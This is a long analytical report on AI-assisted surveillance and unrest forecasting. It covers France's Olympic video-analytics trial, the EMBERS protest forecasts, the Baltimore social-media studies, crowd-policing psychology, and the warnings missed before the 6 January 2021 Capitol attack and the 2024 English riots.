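The users' best argument for continuing was that nobody can watch all the cameras. SNCF has about 70,000 of them and only a few dozen video operators. The Paris police said that the software helped officers choose which images to look at, and that it would be more useful once the extra forces had left. RATP reported that it had halved its response time after an alert. The number of abandoned objects on its network had more than tripled between 2019 and 2023. In September 2024 the prefect of police told a parliamentary committee that the prefecture would push for a renewal.

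The police also wanted looser rules. During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables three nights in a row. Not yet knowing the cause, the police considered using the software to find out when the culprit came, but decided that the law probably did not allow it. Officers identified the animal by watching the video themselves. The police cited the incident to show how restrictive the law was, but it also shows that they could manage without the software.

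Critics worried more about what would follow the trial than about the trial itself. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, called the Olympics a pretext and predicted a ratchet effect, in which accepting event detection would lead to facial recognition. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, feared that operators would obey the software and that cameras would replace staff on the ground. Both argued that detecting a person's outline or gait already involves biometric data. The Comité d'évaluation disagreed, because the software did not use these features to identify anyone.

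The data protection authority, the CNIL, also saw a danger in getting people used to intrusive technology, though it did not oppose every use. In 2022 it said that software looking for suspicious behaviour changes surveillance of the street in degree and nature, and that only a specific law could permit it. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, said that transport companies and local authorities had already been using such software and that the Olympics law gave these practices a legal framework.

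The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), a record of debate in the lower house, contains an early version of the critics' prediction. Ugo Bernalicis, an opposition member, suspected that the government would make the trial permanent whatever the evaluation found, and would justify this by saying that everyone on the ground reported that it worked. Gérald Darmanin, then interior minister, replied that this was indeed what everyone on the ground said.

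Some evidence supports the critics. When asked what else they would like the software to do, RATP staff mentioned following individuals without biometrics, and SNCF operators mentioned searching automatically for people in real time. Paris police staff thought it might help with public order, for example when a march suddenly changes direction. However, the Comité d'évaluation found no cases of use outside the permitted events or places, and no sign of discrimination. It declined to say whether the trial should continue because it considered that a political decision.

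The trial ended on 31 March 2025, according to a later Assemblée nationale document. In late 2026, therefore, the 2023 law no longer authorised use of the software, and any further use needed a new legal basis. An Assemblée nationale report on a bill for the 2030 Winter Games discusses repeating the trial there. A member reporting to the Assemblée nationale on another bill proposed similar rules for shops, to follow on from the 2024 and 2030 Games. The Olympics law aimed solely to keep people safe, whereas the bill for shops aims to prevent property crime. Critics expected this kind of expansion, though it still falls far short of facial recognition.

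### Identifying rioters in October 2026

On the weekend of 17 October 2026, protests over the cost of living turned into rioting and looting across France. In The Korea Times' *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026), a Paris officer describes starting with social media videos, then looking for the same events on security cameras. The officer's unit of about a dozen specialists could use 80,000 cameras, including those in the transport system. The officer had followed four suspected looters from camera to camera, almost to their homes. The prime minister assigned more than 200 investigators to the search. Darmanin, by then justice minister, announced that police would use facial recognition to compare police mugshots with images on social media.

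Police also had software to search the video. Filankembo (2026) reports in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs* that a program called Système V can find a looter from a short typed description and search thousands of hours of footage very quickly. A description of clothing may also fit people who only marched.

These searches show that the police were ready to identify people after a protest, but they don't show that the Olympic trial helped make this possible, since both tools were already in use. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site Disclose that police used facial recognition up to a million times in 2024. They ran the facial recognition searches on a police database that can include people who have been to a police station but never faced prosecution. The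 association considers the legal basis for this very doubtful. The Paris police were testing Système V by January 2025, under separate rules for criminal investigations.

The Olympics law's ban on facial recognition covered only software that watches a crowd live, and this was the main weakness in the protection it offered. Under separate rules, investigators could still use other software on recorded video once they had opened a criminal case. The Comité d'évaluation accepted this distinction and recommended keeping the ban on facial recognition "outside the judicial context". The police can easily open a criminal case after a riot, and they have good reason to do so when people have looted shops. The ban then does not protect peaceful protesters who appear in the same footage.

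The critics' wider claim, that event detection gets the public used to surveillance, is harder to test. In a survey of 1,005 people in December 2024, 81% supported AI cameras that detect dangerous situations without recognising anyone, and 76% supported cameras that recognise individuals. The small difference might mean that people were already used to the idea of being identified. They might also have seen little difference between the two kinds of camera, as only one in five said they knew exactly what the Olympic trial involved.

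Four days after the riots began, *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, 2026) reported that French police were trying out AI to predict crowd movements and prevent riots.

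## Forecasting unrest and deciding when to escalate

Governments tried to predict unrest with software long before the French trial of October 2026. The attempt with the best public record is EMBERS, which began forecasting protests, strikes and other unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research, paid for it, and researchers from Virginia Tech and several other institutions built it. They sent out each forecast as EMBERS made it, and an outside organisation scored the forecasts every month.

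Police need to know how such forecasts affect protests, as well as how accurate they are. A forecast of violence may change how officers behave, which may in turn change how the crowd behaves.

### How EMBERS made and scored a forecast

EMBERS collected tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates, food prices and figures on the use of Tor, a network that hides people's identity online. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), the system produced about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, their reason and a probability.

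Five models generated the warnings. The first searched for announcements, such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. The second estimated the probability of unrest from the number of protest-related words online, economic data and databases of past events. The third searched for tweets containing words like "protest" and "march", added other words that stood out in those tweets, and repeated the search until the list of words stopped changing. In Venezuela in 2014, this method detected protests about a shortage of toilet paper. The fourth measured how topics spread from Twitter users to their followers, and the fifth extrapolated from the patterns of the past three months. Another program then removed duplicates and withheld warnings that were likely to be poor.

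Analysts at MITRE, an American research organisation, compiled a list of real protests from newspapers, and the scoring paired each warning with at most one of them. Under the basic rules, the two had to be in the same country and no more than seven days apart. Each pair received a score out of four:

quality = date + location + type of event + group protesting

A forecast's date, location, event and group are each worth up to one point. The date score falls by a seventh of a point for each day of error. The location score gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. The event score gives a third of a point each for correctly predicting unrest, the reason for it and whether it would be violent. The group score is one point if the group is right and zero if it is wrong.

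Suppose EMBERS forecasts that factory workers in São Paulo will riot over wages on 10 June. On 12 June, teachers in Campinas, a city in the same state, march peacefully over wages. The warning scores 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the location, 0.67 for the event and 0 for the group, a total of 2.05. It can count as correct under the basic rules, even though the city and group were wrong and there was no riot. Whether the event is violent accounts for only a third of a point, although that is what a police commander would most want to know.

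Lead time is also easy to misread, because it is the number of days from the warning to the newspaper report, not to the protest. If people march on Monday and the paper reports it on Wednesday, a warning sent on Tuesday has a lead time of one day.

### What EMBERS caught and missed

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) compares the results with IARPA's targets. Precision is the share of warnings that matched a real event, and recall is the share of real events that matched a warning.

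| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Average quality score | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

These are good results for a hard task, though the quality score missed its target every time. The results also varied by country. In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined, precision was 100% in Paraguay and 45% in Brazil. In quiet months, EMBERS did about as well as a simple model that assumed protests would continue at their recent rate. It was more useful during upheavals, and in 2013 it made almost twice as many completely correct forecasts as the simple model.

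EMBERS still missed the start of the largest upheaval. In June 2013 a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off protests that eventually drew millions of Brazilians. EMBERS tracked the protests only after they had begun to grow and spread to other cities. About 68% of its warnings in this period came from the model that looked for announcements. Much of its success therefore came from finding plans that people had already announced, which police can also learn about by reading event pages or talking to organisers.

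Two later failures came from problems with recognising dates. EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico for 1 December 2014, but not its size or the cities where it would take place. Protesters had been writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software could not read. In March 2015 about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of their president, and EMBERS detected the start of the protests but not the sudden surge. The team had recently replaced its date-recognition software and adapted the new version to Portuguese by translating its Spanish rules. The translated rules were not good enough, which most affected the model that looked for announcements.

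Muthiah and colleagues think spontaneous protests are harder to forecast because researchers may know that people are angry without knowing which event will bring them onto the streets. For example, a video of police brutality may or may not start a mass movement.

### Forecasting since EMBERS

Some newer systems forecast armed conflict but not protests. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protests around the world, publishes weekly forecasts for every country and province. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the forecasts cover battles, explosions and violence against civilians over the next six four-week periods, but not demonstrations.

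Protesters in Bolivia often block main roads. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) describes a system that forecasts which days will have roadblocks, using the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks and language-model features from news headlines. In a test on 1,762 days, the system predicted 78% of the days with roadblocks one day ahead, and 51% of its alerts were correct.

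There were roadblocks on about 40% of days, so those figures mean that in 100 days the system would catch about 31 of the 40 days with roadblocks and raise about 30 false alarms. An alert would raise the probability of a roadblock from 40% to 51%, which might help a haulage company plan its deliveries but would hardly justify sending riot police. These figures slightly overstate the system's accuracy, because the researchers chose the alert threshold using the same days on which they tested the system. At a higher threshold, 66% of alerts were correct, but the system caught only 20% of roadblock days. The system also could not predict which road protesters would block. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti intend it for logistics and warn against using it to criminalise protest.

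A simple statistical model that used only the record of past roadblocks was better at distinguishing the two kinds of day a day ahead, but its probabilities were less reliable. News text alone was almost useless.

Results for general-purpose language models are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) examined whether such models could forecast violence from what they had learned in training. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, could predict sharp rises in deaths from armed conflict in 22 countries. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event. GPT-4o predicted no rises in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, and missed all five that occurred. A simple regression using eleven figures about recent violence, and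 no country names, did better overall than either model. Giving the models recent event counts made their overall results worse.

Newer work is more encouraging. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how social events would unfold, with names and dates changed so that models could not rely on memory. Every language model beat two simple rules of thumb. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) used 4,974 questions about many kinds of events, including some from ACLED. The best of its four models had an average squared error about 25% higher than existing forecasts from markets, crowds of forecasters and statistical models, but combining the models with those forecasts reduced the error by 3.35%. A language model may therefore be more useful as a check on an experienced planner than as a replacement. None of these studies tested whether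 models could predict if a particular march would turn violent.

### Moral language and arrests in Baltimore

In April 2015 Freddie Gray, a Black man, died after being injured in police custody in Baltimore. Weeks of protest followed, some of it violent. Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018) studied whether the language people used on Twitter could help predict the violence.

They bought tweets from cities where people had protested about Gray's death. Trained coders labelled 4,800 tweets according to whether they expressed a moral concern, such as fairness or harm. A neural network trained on these examples, with about 89% accuracy, then labelled 18 million tweets. Of the 27 days in the study, 12 had no protest, 11 had peaceful protests and only four had violent ones. On the violent days there were 1.88 times as many moral tweets as on days without a protest. Peaceful protests had no clear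 effect.

That result cannot show whether the tweets or the riot came first, since people also tweet about a riot after it starts. So the researchers compared the average number of moral tweets over four hours with the number of arrests in Baltimore in the following hour. When moral tweets rose by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, arrests were 27% higher. At the average of 3.1 arrests an hour, that would be less than one extra arrest. Arrests also predicted later moral tweets.

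Three experiments then looked at attitudes to violence. The first asked 275 people about those who had protested against a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. People who saw such protest as a moral issue were somewhat more willing to accept violence against the far right, though most participants leaned against it. In the other two, with 201 and 289 people, the researchers told some participants that most Americans shared their moral values and others that few did. Seeing the protest as a moral issue was linked to accepting violence only among those who believed that most people agreed with them. The last experiment suggested that believing others agreed with them made people more certain of their views. However, saying in a questionnaire that violence is acceptable is very different from committing it.

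Mooijman and Hoover call the Baltimore results suggestive, not conclusive, but propose that policymakers use social networks to track and predict violence. Rice Business, a university publication, goes further and suggests that police could use the trend to pinpoint when outrage might turn deadly. The study does not support such precision because it had no hourly record of violence and instead used arrests, which depend on police decisions. If commanders saw angry tweets and ordered more arrests, the data would show the same pattern even if the crowd had not changed.

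The tweets also came from many cities, so a rise in moral language did not show which streets in Baltimore were dangerous. The study did not compare possible responses, so the correlation gave a commander no basis for choosing between sending riot police, asking community leaders to talk to the crowd, and publishing more information about how Gray had died. A tweet calling Gray's death an injustice would probably count as moral language, even though the right to protest exists to protect such speech.

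### Matching protesters' photographs

Police were meanwhile using a more direct tool, software from a company called Geofeedia that showed them what people in a chosen area were posting on social media. It drew on at least eight platforms, including Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Baltimore Public Records Request* (2020). Technical.ly (2016) reports that Baltimore County police, who were helping the city force, had renewed their contract with the company a week before the protests. Geofeedia offered to draw perimeters around key places, set up automatic alerts and send information to a detective's team by email and text message.

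In a case study that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained, Geofeedia wrote that police had sometimes run social media photographs through facial recognition, found rioters with outstanding warrants and arrested them "directly from the crowd" (quoted in Baltimore Fishbowl). A photograph that someone posted to support a friend at the protest could thus have helped police arrest the friend, perhaps on a warrant that had nothing to do with the protest.

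The case study was promotional material, so it should be treated with caution. An ACLU lawyer told CBS News that the practice would be appalling if the claim was true. The published extracts do not give the number of arrests or of people the software wrongly matched. The ACLU of Maryland pointed out that nobody had audited the use of the state's facial recognition system in the five years it had existed.

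Both police forces defended their monitoring of social media. Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's access to their data in September 2016, after the ACLU told them privately what it had found. Twitter did the same after the ACLU published its findings in October. Geofeedia employees had boasted in emails of a confidential agreement with Facebook and of access to private information, but the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) notes that nobody could independently verify these claims.

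### How police action changes crowds

Forecasting systems usually treat unrest as having causes outside the police. In the elaborated social identity model, which the psychologists Reicher, Stott and Drury developed, crowds and police produce unrest together. People in a crowd act partly on a shared sense of who they are and what is right for people like them to do, and how the police treat them can change that sense.

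*Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2006) explains the process with the London poll tax riot of 1990. At first most demonstrators considered themselves peaceful and different from the few who wanted to fight the police. After a sit-down protest on the route, officers came to see the whole crowd as a threat and used force without distinguishing much between people. The demonstrators now shared the experience of being attacked, and many came to see resistance as legitimate and the fighters as part of their group. Their resistance confirmed the officers' belief that the crowd was hostile, and the officers used more force.

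The 2004 European football championship in Portugal allowed a rough comparison of two ways of policing England fans, who had a reputation for violence. The PSP, which polices the cities, used a low-profile approach that the researchers had helped to design. Officers near the fans wore ordinary uniforms, talked to people early and used force only against those causing trouble, while riot squads waited out of sight. The GNR, which polices small towns, relied more on visible riot squads and on force against the crowd as a whole.

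On 21 June the PSP had intelligence that Croatian hooligans planned to confront England fans in Lisbon. At least 3,000 England fans were in the Rossio, a central square, and only a handful of uniformed officers and a few in plain clothes were there. About 75 young Croatians arrived, and some covered their faces and collected bottles. Some England fans prepared to fight, but one walked over and told the police what was happening. The Croatians soon left. The danger was real, since police reported that a similar group assaulted England fans on an underground train about four hours later.

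Events went differently in Albufeira, a resort in the GNR's area. In the early hours of 16 June, about 20 England fans attacked a bar with chairs and tables. Police responded with a baton charge. Most of the other 400 or so fans moved away, and some criticised the attackers, but an officer knocked one of these critics to the ground. When someone threw a plastic chair, police charged the entire crowd, and more fans began to confront the officers. After things had calmed down, officers again struck fans standing at a junction.

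Fans started the violence in Albufeira, so the model better explains why it spread than why it began. The comparison is also imperfect because one setting was a resort's bar strip at two in the morning and the other a city square in the afternoon, and because the researchers who observed the events had advised one of the two forces. Travel bans on known hooligans may have helped keep the tournament calm, but they would not explain the difference between Lisbon and Albufeira. *Tackling football hooliganism* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2008) later added data from structured observations and a survey of fans.

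Even under low-profile policing, high-risk matches had an average of seven officers near every 100 fans, according to Scientific American. The approach may not work as well at protests, because football fans rarely gather out of anger at the police, whereas the protesters in Baltimore did.

### Can a forecast cause the violence it predicts?

A forecast of violence may lead police to arrive expecting a fight, treat everyone as a threat and so help to start one. Some evidence supports each step, though it doesn't come from forecasting software. Stott (2003) surveyed Belgian gendarmes for *Police expectations and the control of English soccer fans at "Euro 2000"* and found that they tended to see England fans in general as dangerous, a view consistent with using force indiscriminately. The poll tax riot and Albufeira suggest that such force can spread a conflict.

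This would also make the software look better than it is. Suppose a program flags 100 of 200 marches at random. With ordinary policing, each march has a 10% chance of turning violent. Police send riot squads to the flagged marches, and their tactics raise the chance to 30%. On average, 30 of the flagged marches turn violent, compared with 10 of the others. The program appears to have found marches three times as dangerous as the others. If its developers train the next version on these results, it may learn to flag more marches of the same kind.

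Good policing, by contrast, can make an accurate forecast look wrong. If officers respond to a correct warning by calming the situation, the march stays peaceful and the warning counts as a false alarm. To measure the forecasts' accuracy, a force would have to record how it responded to each one. It could also withhold some forecasts from commanders, at least for low-risk events, and compare the outcomes. This problem probably affected EMBERS less because its warnings went to IARPA and government analysts, and neither account of the system describes police acting on them.

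Police can respond to a forecast of violence without using force. In Lisbon they had a warning of violence but kept their riot squads out of sight. The warning was about one group of Croatian fans, so the police had no reason to treat thousands of England fans as dangerous. A commander could also leave riot gear in the vans when the forecast risk is low, or send dialogue officers, who talk to organisers and protesters before and during a march, when it is high. Muthiah and colleagues suggest that governments could use forecasts to respond to people's grievances before they protest, but accept that governments could also abuse the forecasts.

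This is a good reply, but it depends on what the forecast contains. EMBERS forecasts specified a city and a broad category of people, such as students or farm workers. That might help a force decide how many officers to have available, but it does not identify the few people who may be violent. It could also encourage officers to treat the whole category as suspect. Commanders also have more reason to fear ignoring a warning than overreacting to one. If they choose a light approach and a riot follows, an inquiry will ask why, as happened after warnings were missed before the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. But if they send riot police and the crowd fights back, the forecast will seem to have been right.

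### Escalation decisions on record

There are few documented cases of software output influencing a decision to escalate. In the French Olympic trial, no density alert led anyone to send a team. The Baltimore tweet study was done after the events, so commanders did not have its results at the time.

The clearest case comes from Geofeedia's promotional material. On 27 April 2015, the day of Gray's funeral, the company alerted the county detective to online chatter about high school students who planned to leave class and travel to a protest at Mondawmin Mall. The detective's team told local police, who intercepted the students. The detective said in the case study, which Spin quotes, that some students had already hijacked a bus and that police found "backpacks full of rocks, bottles, and fence posts".

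If that is accurate, the alert gave police useful information about a real danger. But the quoted account omits how many students they stopped and how many of those were carrying nothing dangerous. Many students travel to and from school through the bus station next to the mall, so being there was weak evidence that a student intended to riot. Rioters burned police cars and a pharmacy that evening, and the company's account offers no way to tell whether stopping the students prevented worse violence or made people angrier.

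## Warnings missed before the US Capitol attack and the 2024 English riots

On 6 January 2021 more than 2,000 people entered the US Capitol while Congress met to certify Donald Trump's defeat in the presidential election. Rioters assaulted at least 174 police officers. For weeks beforehand, people had talked on social media about bringing guns and storming the building. Gary Peters, who chaired a Senate committee that investigated the attack, said it was "essentially planned in plain sight", according to Lawfare's *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6*.

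A warning can fail because nobody finds it, the people who find it do not believe it, or they do not pass it on to those who need it. Monitoring software mainly helps people find warnings. The investigations into the 6 January attack were detailed enough to show how much of the failure better software could have prevented.

### What the agencies had found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten agencies that had helped to prepare for 6 January or held information about it. According to GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2022), all ten had seen public posts about the planned events, and seven knew of potential violence. The agencies found the posts by searching the web by hand, or received them from each other and from social media companies. GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023) counts 27 threat reports about 6 January that agencies had written before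 the attack.

The FBI received some alarming warnings before the Capitol attack. A report by the Democratic majority of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC, 2023) lists a December 2020 tip that the Proud Boys, a far-right group, planned to "literally kill people". On 24 December, the social network Parler sent the FBI a user's threats to kill politicians and assemble an armed force of 150,000.

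The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has an intelligence office whose "collectors" search public posts for threats. On 2 January one of them found people sharing a map of the Capitol and wrote to a colleague, "I feel like people are actually going to try and hurt politicians."

Before the Capitol attack, the FBI did not ask its field offices to check what their informants knew, which its deputy director later called a "basic step that was missed". The Justice Department's inspector general found that 26 FBI informants were in Washington for the events (DOJ OIG, 2024). Their earlier reports were no more specific than the tips and social media posts the FBI already had. The inspector general also found no potentially critical intelligence at the FBI that other law enforcement agencies lacked. Asking the field offices would probably have added little, though nobody can know what the informants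 would have said.

### The FBI's change of software

The FBI used a product from the company Dataminr to monitor social media until the contract expired on 31 December 2020. Staff entered key terms and received an alert when a post matched one. Another company, ZeroFox, took over on 1 January 2021.

The FBI's Washington office learned of the switch to ZeroFox on the last day of the old contract. Jennifer Moore, who ran the office's intelligence division, wrote, "Is this the first notice we have gotten? Ughhh." By 2 January her staff had ZeroFox accounts but no automatic searches. On 3 January they were still setting up the searches and warned that their monitoring "might be slightly degraded" during the protests. The FBI assigned extra analysts to search by hand, which Moore described as more laborious.

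The FBI's switch from Dataminr to ZeroFox was plainly badly timed, but its effect on the outcome is uncertain. Moore later said the switch "absolutely changed" how her office looked at social media, whereas the deputy director at the time did not recall whether the FBI had lost any capability. HSGAC does not identify a decisive post that Dataminr would have caught and ZeroFox missed. More alerts would probably have revealed more threats like those the FBI already had. The stronger argument for Dataminr is that it saved analysts time, which they could have used to work out what the threats meant together.

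### Where the warnings stopped

| Agency | What it had | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 45 emails from Parler about terrorism threats | Staff logged information from nine |
| DHS intelligence office | Posts about storming Congress with guns | Collectors dismissed them as exaggeration |
| Capitol Police | A 3 January assessment that protesters would target Congress | Later assessments left this out |
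| Park Police | FBI information about an armed group planning to wait outside the city | None of its seven threat reports mentioned it |
| Senate Sergeant at Arms | Its own reports of possible violence | It did not send them to the office that manages the Capitol building |

FBI policy required staff to log tips about potential terrorist threats, including those they did not find credible. GAO received no explanation of what happened to the 36 Parler emails that staff did not log. Some may have arrived too late to matter, because the count includes emails up to 20 January, two weeks after the attack.

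The Capitol Police most needed a clear warning. They knew that protesters might be armed and might target Congress, yet they planned for a manageable, largely nonviolent protest. Their intelligence division sent its 3 January assessment only to sergeants and above. In a later survey, 159 of the 315 officers who replied said they had received too little or no information and guidance beforehand. The force had almost 1,800 officers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply, but the restricted distribution of the assessment supports their account.

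Even a good warning could move slowly through DHS. On the morning of 5 January, a collector drafted a report about a post by someone looking for a place where armed people could park near Washington. According to GAO, this person claimed to have enough ammunition to "win a small war". A colleague objected that the post was exaggeration, but the department's lawyers approved the report by phone the same morning and in writing just after midnight. The collector's supervisors did not request the last approval they needed until 5:22 p.m. on 6 January, three hours after rioters had broken into the Capitol. The office published the report on 8 January but still did not send it to the Capitol Police.

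Agencies could act on threats involving a named person or a particular plan, but had more trouble using dozens of vague threats to judge the risk for the whole day. After a tip that a member of the Proud Boys had bought weapons and body armour and was flying to Washington to incite violence, Secret Service staff found and interviewed the person at the airport. When the Capitol Police learned that a group planned to surround the Capitol, they sent out a platoon of riot officers an hour earlier than scheduled.

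### Why analysts dismissed the threats

HSGAC criticises the FBI for dismissing threats one at a time. Suppose 50 people each post a threat, and each has only a 2% chance of carrying it out. An analyst who looks at any one of them can reasonably call it unlikely. But if the 50 act independently, the chance that at least one of them will do it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

People who threaten violence in the same online group may also encourage each other, which would make it more likely that several act together.

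The DHS collectors also doubted the threats because they did not believe that anyone could storm the Capitol. The department's inspector general interviewed them for *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022). On 4 January one collector found posts that seemed to threaten police officers, and colleagues on the same shift agreed that the posts should be reported. The shift was about to end, so the collector emailed the posts to the next two shifts. Collectors on those shifts judged them hypothetical, vague or exaggerated, a supervisor agreed, and nobody wrote a report.

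The DHS collectors also misapplied their own rules. American law protects much violent talk, but not "true threats", which seriously express an intention to commit unlawful violence, or incitement to imminent lawless action that is likely to occur. DHS guidance allowed collectors to report both. It also allowed them to report posts that added to knowledge of a group already considered a threat, or that showed a risk of violence at a time of heightened threat. Once collectors decided that a post was exaggeration, they did not consider these other grounds. A senior official told the inspector general that the collectors were not working under a heightened threat at the time, but the intelligence office had issued more than 15 warnings that the threat from domestic extremists was heightened.

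Past protests also misled the agencies. Trump's supporters and opponents had fought in Washington in November, when one person was stabbed, and in December, when four were. The acting homeland security secretary's "main concern" for January was therefore more fighting between the two sides. The official in charge of the analysis said the mayor's request that counter-protesters stay at home had a "major" influence on the DHS office's estimate of the danger. The request may well have reduced the risk of street fights, but it did not protect Congress.

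DHS analysts also used a checklist of eight signs that a protest might turn violent. They found five signs, at least in part, for protests in Portland, Oregon, in September 2020, and published the result for other agencies. For 6 January they found seven, but presented them only at an internal briefing that morning. The checklist is a crude guide, because many peaceful marches also attract prominent people and are announced long in advance, which are two of its signs. Even so, it gave DHS more reason to warn the police about 6 January than about Portland.

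### Did criticism over Portland make analysts hesitate?

The collectors also attributed their silence to the criticism their office had faced in the summer of 2020 for its reports on racial justice protests in Portland. A later DHS review, which HSGAC quotes, found that managers had pressed staff to connect the protests to antifa, a loose left-wing movement, without good evidence of what motivated the violent protesters. The office compiled at least 34 background reports on people arrested there, which the reviewers said "essentially amounted to dossiers". Its acting head hoped they would reveal a mastermind behind the violence. The office also improperly released three reports about journalists.

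The director responsible for the collectors checked 366 reports from May to August 2020, and the office withdrew 23 of them, about 6%. In October, the office began requiring a lawyer and an oversight officer to approve every election-related report.

There is good evidence that the scrutiny affected the collectors. Of the 24 staff in their branch, 22 told the inspector general that it had changed how they approached 6 January, and one described a "chilling effect". Staff who had just missed a major attack had an obvious reason to blame their critics, but messages from the time support their account. On 3 January a collector wrote that there were threats but "our threshold is just very high now".

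Other evidence suggests that hesitation was only part of the problem. Of the office's 21 collectors, 16 had been in the job for less than a year, and their training was poor. They also doubted that an attack on the Capitol was possible. The one time a collector pressed for a report, the lawyers approved it within two hours, but the collector's colleague and supervisors held it up. The FBI had not written the Portland reports, but its staff dismissed threats in much the same way.

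Critics had objected to dossiers on protesters and reports on journalists, not to warnings about people who wanted to hang politicians. New managers responded by raising the threshold, telling collectors to report only threats they were confident were real. A senior official later said that this had gone too far. Guidance from 2018, which was in force throughout, did not justify the reports that the office had to withdraw, but it did allow some of the warnings that collectors held back in January. The staff needed to understand this guidance, and less criticism would not have helped them do so.

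After the attack, the office again told collectors to consider the general risk of violence as well as explicit threats. DHS OIG (2022), published in July, found that the office had begun to revise its training, draft new policies and upgrade its technology. The inspector general closed two of the audit's four recommendations. These changes do not remove the risk that the office will again report too much.

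### The riots after Southport

On 29 July 2024 an attacker stabbed three young girls to death in Southport, in northwest England. False rumours spread online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, and anti-migrant riots then went on for more than a week in England and Northern Ireland. Gulf News' *Watchdog flags UK police failures over anti-immigration riots* reports that more than 300 officers were injured, 54 of whom went to hospital.

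The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to review the police response to the 2024 riots. In the first part of its review, published in December 2024, HMICFRS concluded that the risk of disorder had been greater than the police believed. Rowe's *Midsummer riots report* lists some of the signs, including disorder at hotels housing asylum seekers in 2023 and violence in London around Armistice Day that November. Police leaders accepted that they should have activated the national plan for moving officers between forces sooner.

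The second part, HMICFRS's *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, appeared in May 2025 and covered intelligence, social media and criminal investigations. According to a summary by the office of Cheshire's police and crime commissioner (Cheshire PCC, 2025), police intelligence systems were fragmented and failed to anticipate the scale of the disorder. Forces had no coherent way to monitor or act on community tensions and online threats, and little ability to counter harmful posts. The inspectors did find that most forces investigated the offences quickly and thoroughly afterwards.

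The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents chief constables, responded to the first part of the inspectors' report by stressing that it was written with hindsight (NPCC, 2024). Officers had been dealing with outbreaks in many unpredictable places, with scattered intelligence. This is a fair defence of the commanders, but scattered intelligence was one of the inspectors' criticisms.

The chief constables objected more strongly to the second part. Police Professional's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* reports their argument that police "cannot and should not regulate social media". They have a good point about harmful posts, because police could easily abuse a power to decide which rumours people may read. However, police do not need that power to notice a rumour, publish a correction or send officers to a hotel that a crowd may attack.

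American agencies knew the date and place of the protest weeks ahead. In England, a murder unrelated to any protest set off riots within days, so a program searching for plots in early July would have found no plan for them. The police could have known in which towns people had already targeted hotels, and how angry local groups were. Once the rumours began, fast monitoring could also have shown where people were telling each other to gather.

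Police and crime commissioners drew a less technical lesson. In *HMICFRS review of police handling of intelligence during 2024 disorder*, their association, the APCC, agrees with the chief inspector that good intelligence depends on neighbourhood policing, and supports a government plan for 13,000 more neighbourhood officers. Officers who know an area may well hear of trouble early, and residents may be more willing to believe them when they correct a rumour. But the commissioners had supported neighbourhood policing long before the riots, and the riots do not show whether it would have given an earlier warning.

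### Searching a million posts

Police could try to find threats by having software scan every post, but real plots are extremely rare among angry posts. The share of posts that reveal a real plot, called the base rate, largely determines how likely an alert is to be correct.

Suppose that a million posts mention a coming protest and that ten of them come from people who are really planning an attack. A program flags 90% of the real plots and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It finds nine of the ten plots, but it also flags 1% of 999,990 harmless posts, or about 10,000. The chance that any one alert is real is

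real alerts ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. The program is right about 99% of the posts it reads and wrong about more than 99.9% of the people it flags. As with facial recognition, an error rate means little until one knows what it is divided by.

The table shows what happens if developers improve the program.

| Real plots flagged | Harmless posts flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real |
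|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |

Catching more of the plots hardly changes the value of an alert, because there are only ten to catch. Flagging fewer harmless posts helps much more. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the original program would keep 21 collectors, the number DHS had, busy for two working weeks. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they could finish in a day, but analysts would still look into around 1,000 innocent people for something they said about a protest.

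Such low rates are also hard to reach, because the harmless posts that a program is most likely to flag are those that sound like real threats. Someone who writes "bring rope" may be planning a murder or showing off to friends. A second program would not remove many of these errors if it flagged the same posts. Meanwhile, people with a serious plan can use private messages or delete what they wrote, as DHS analysts warned that some might do before 6 January.

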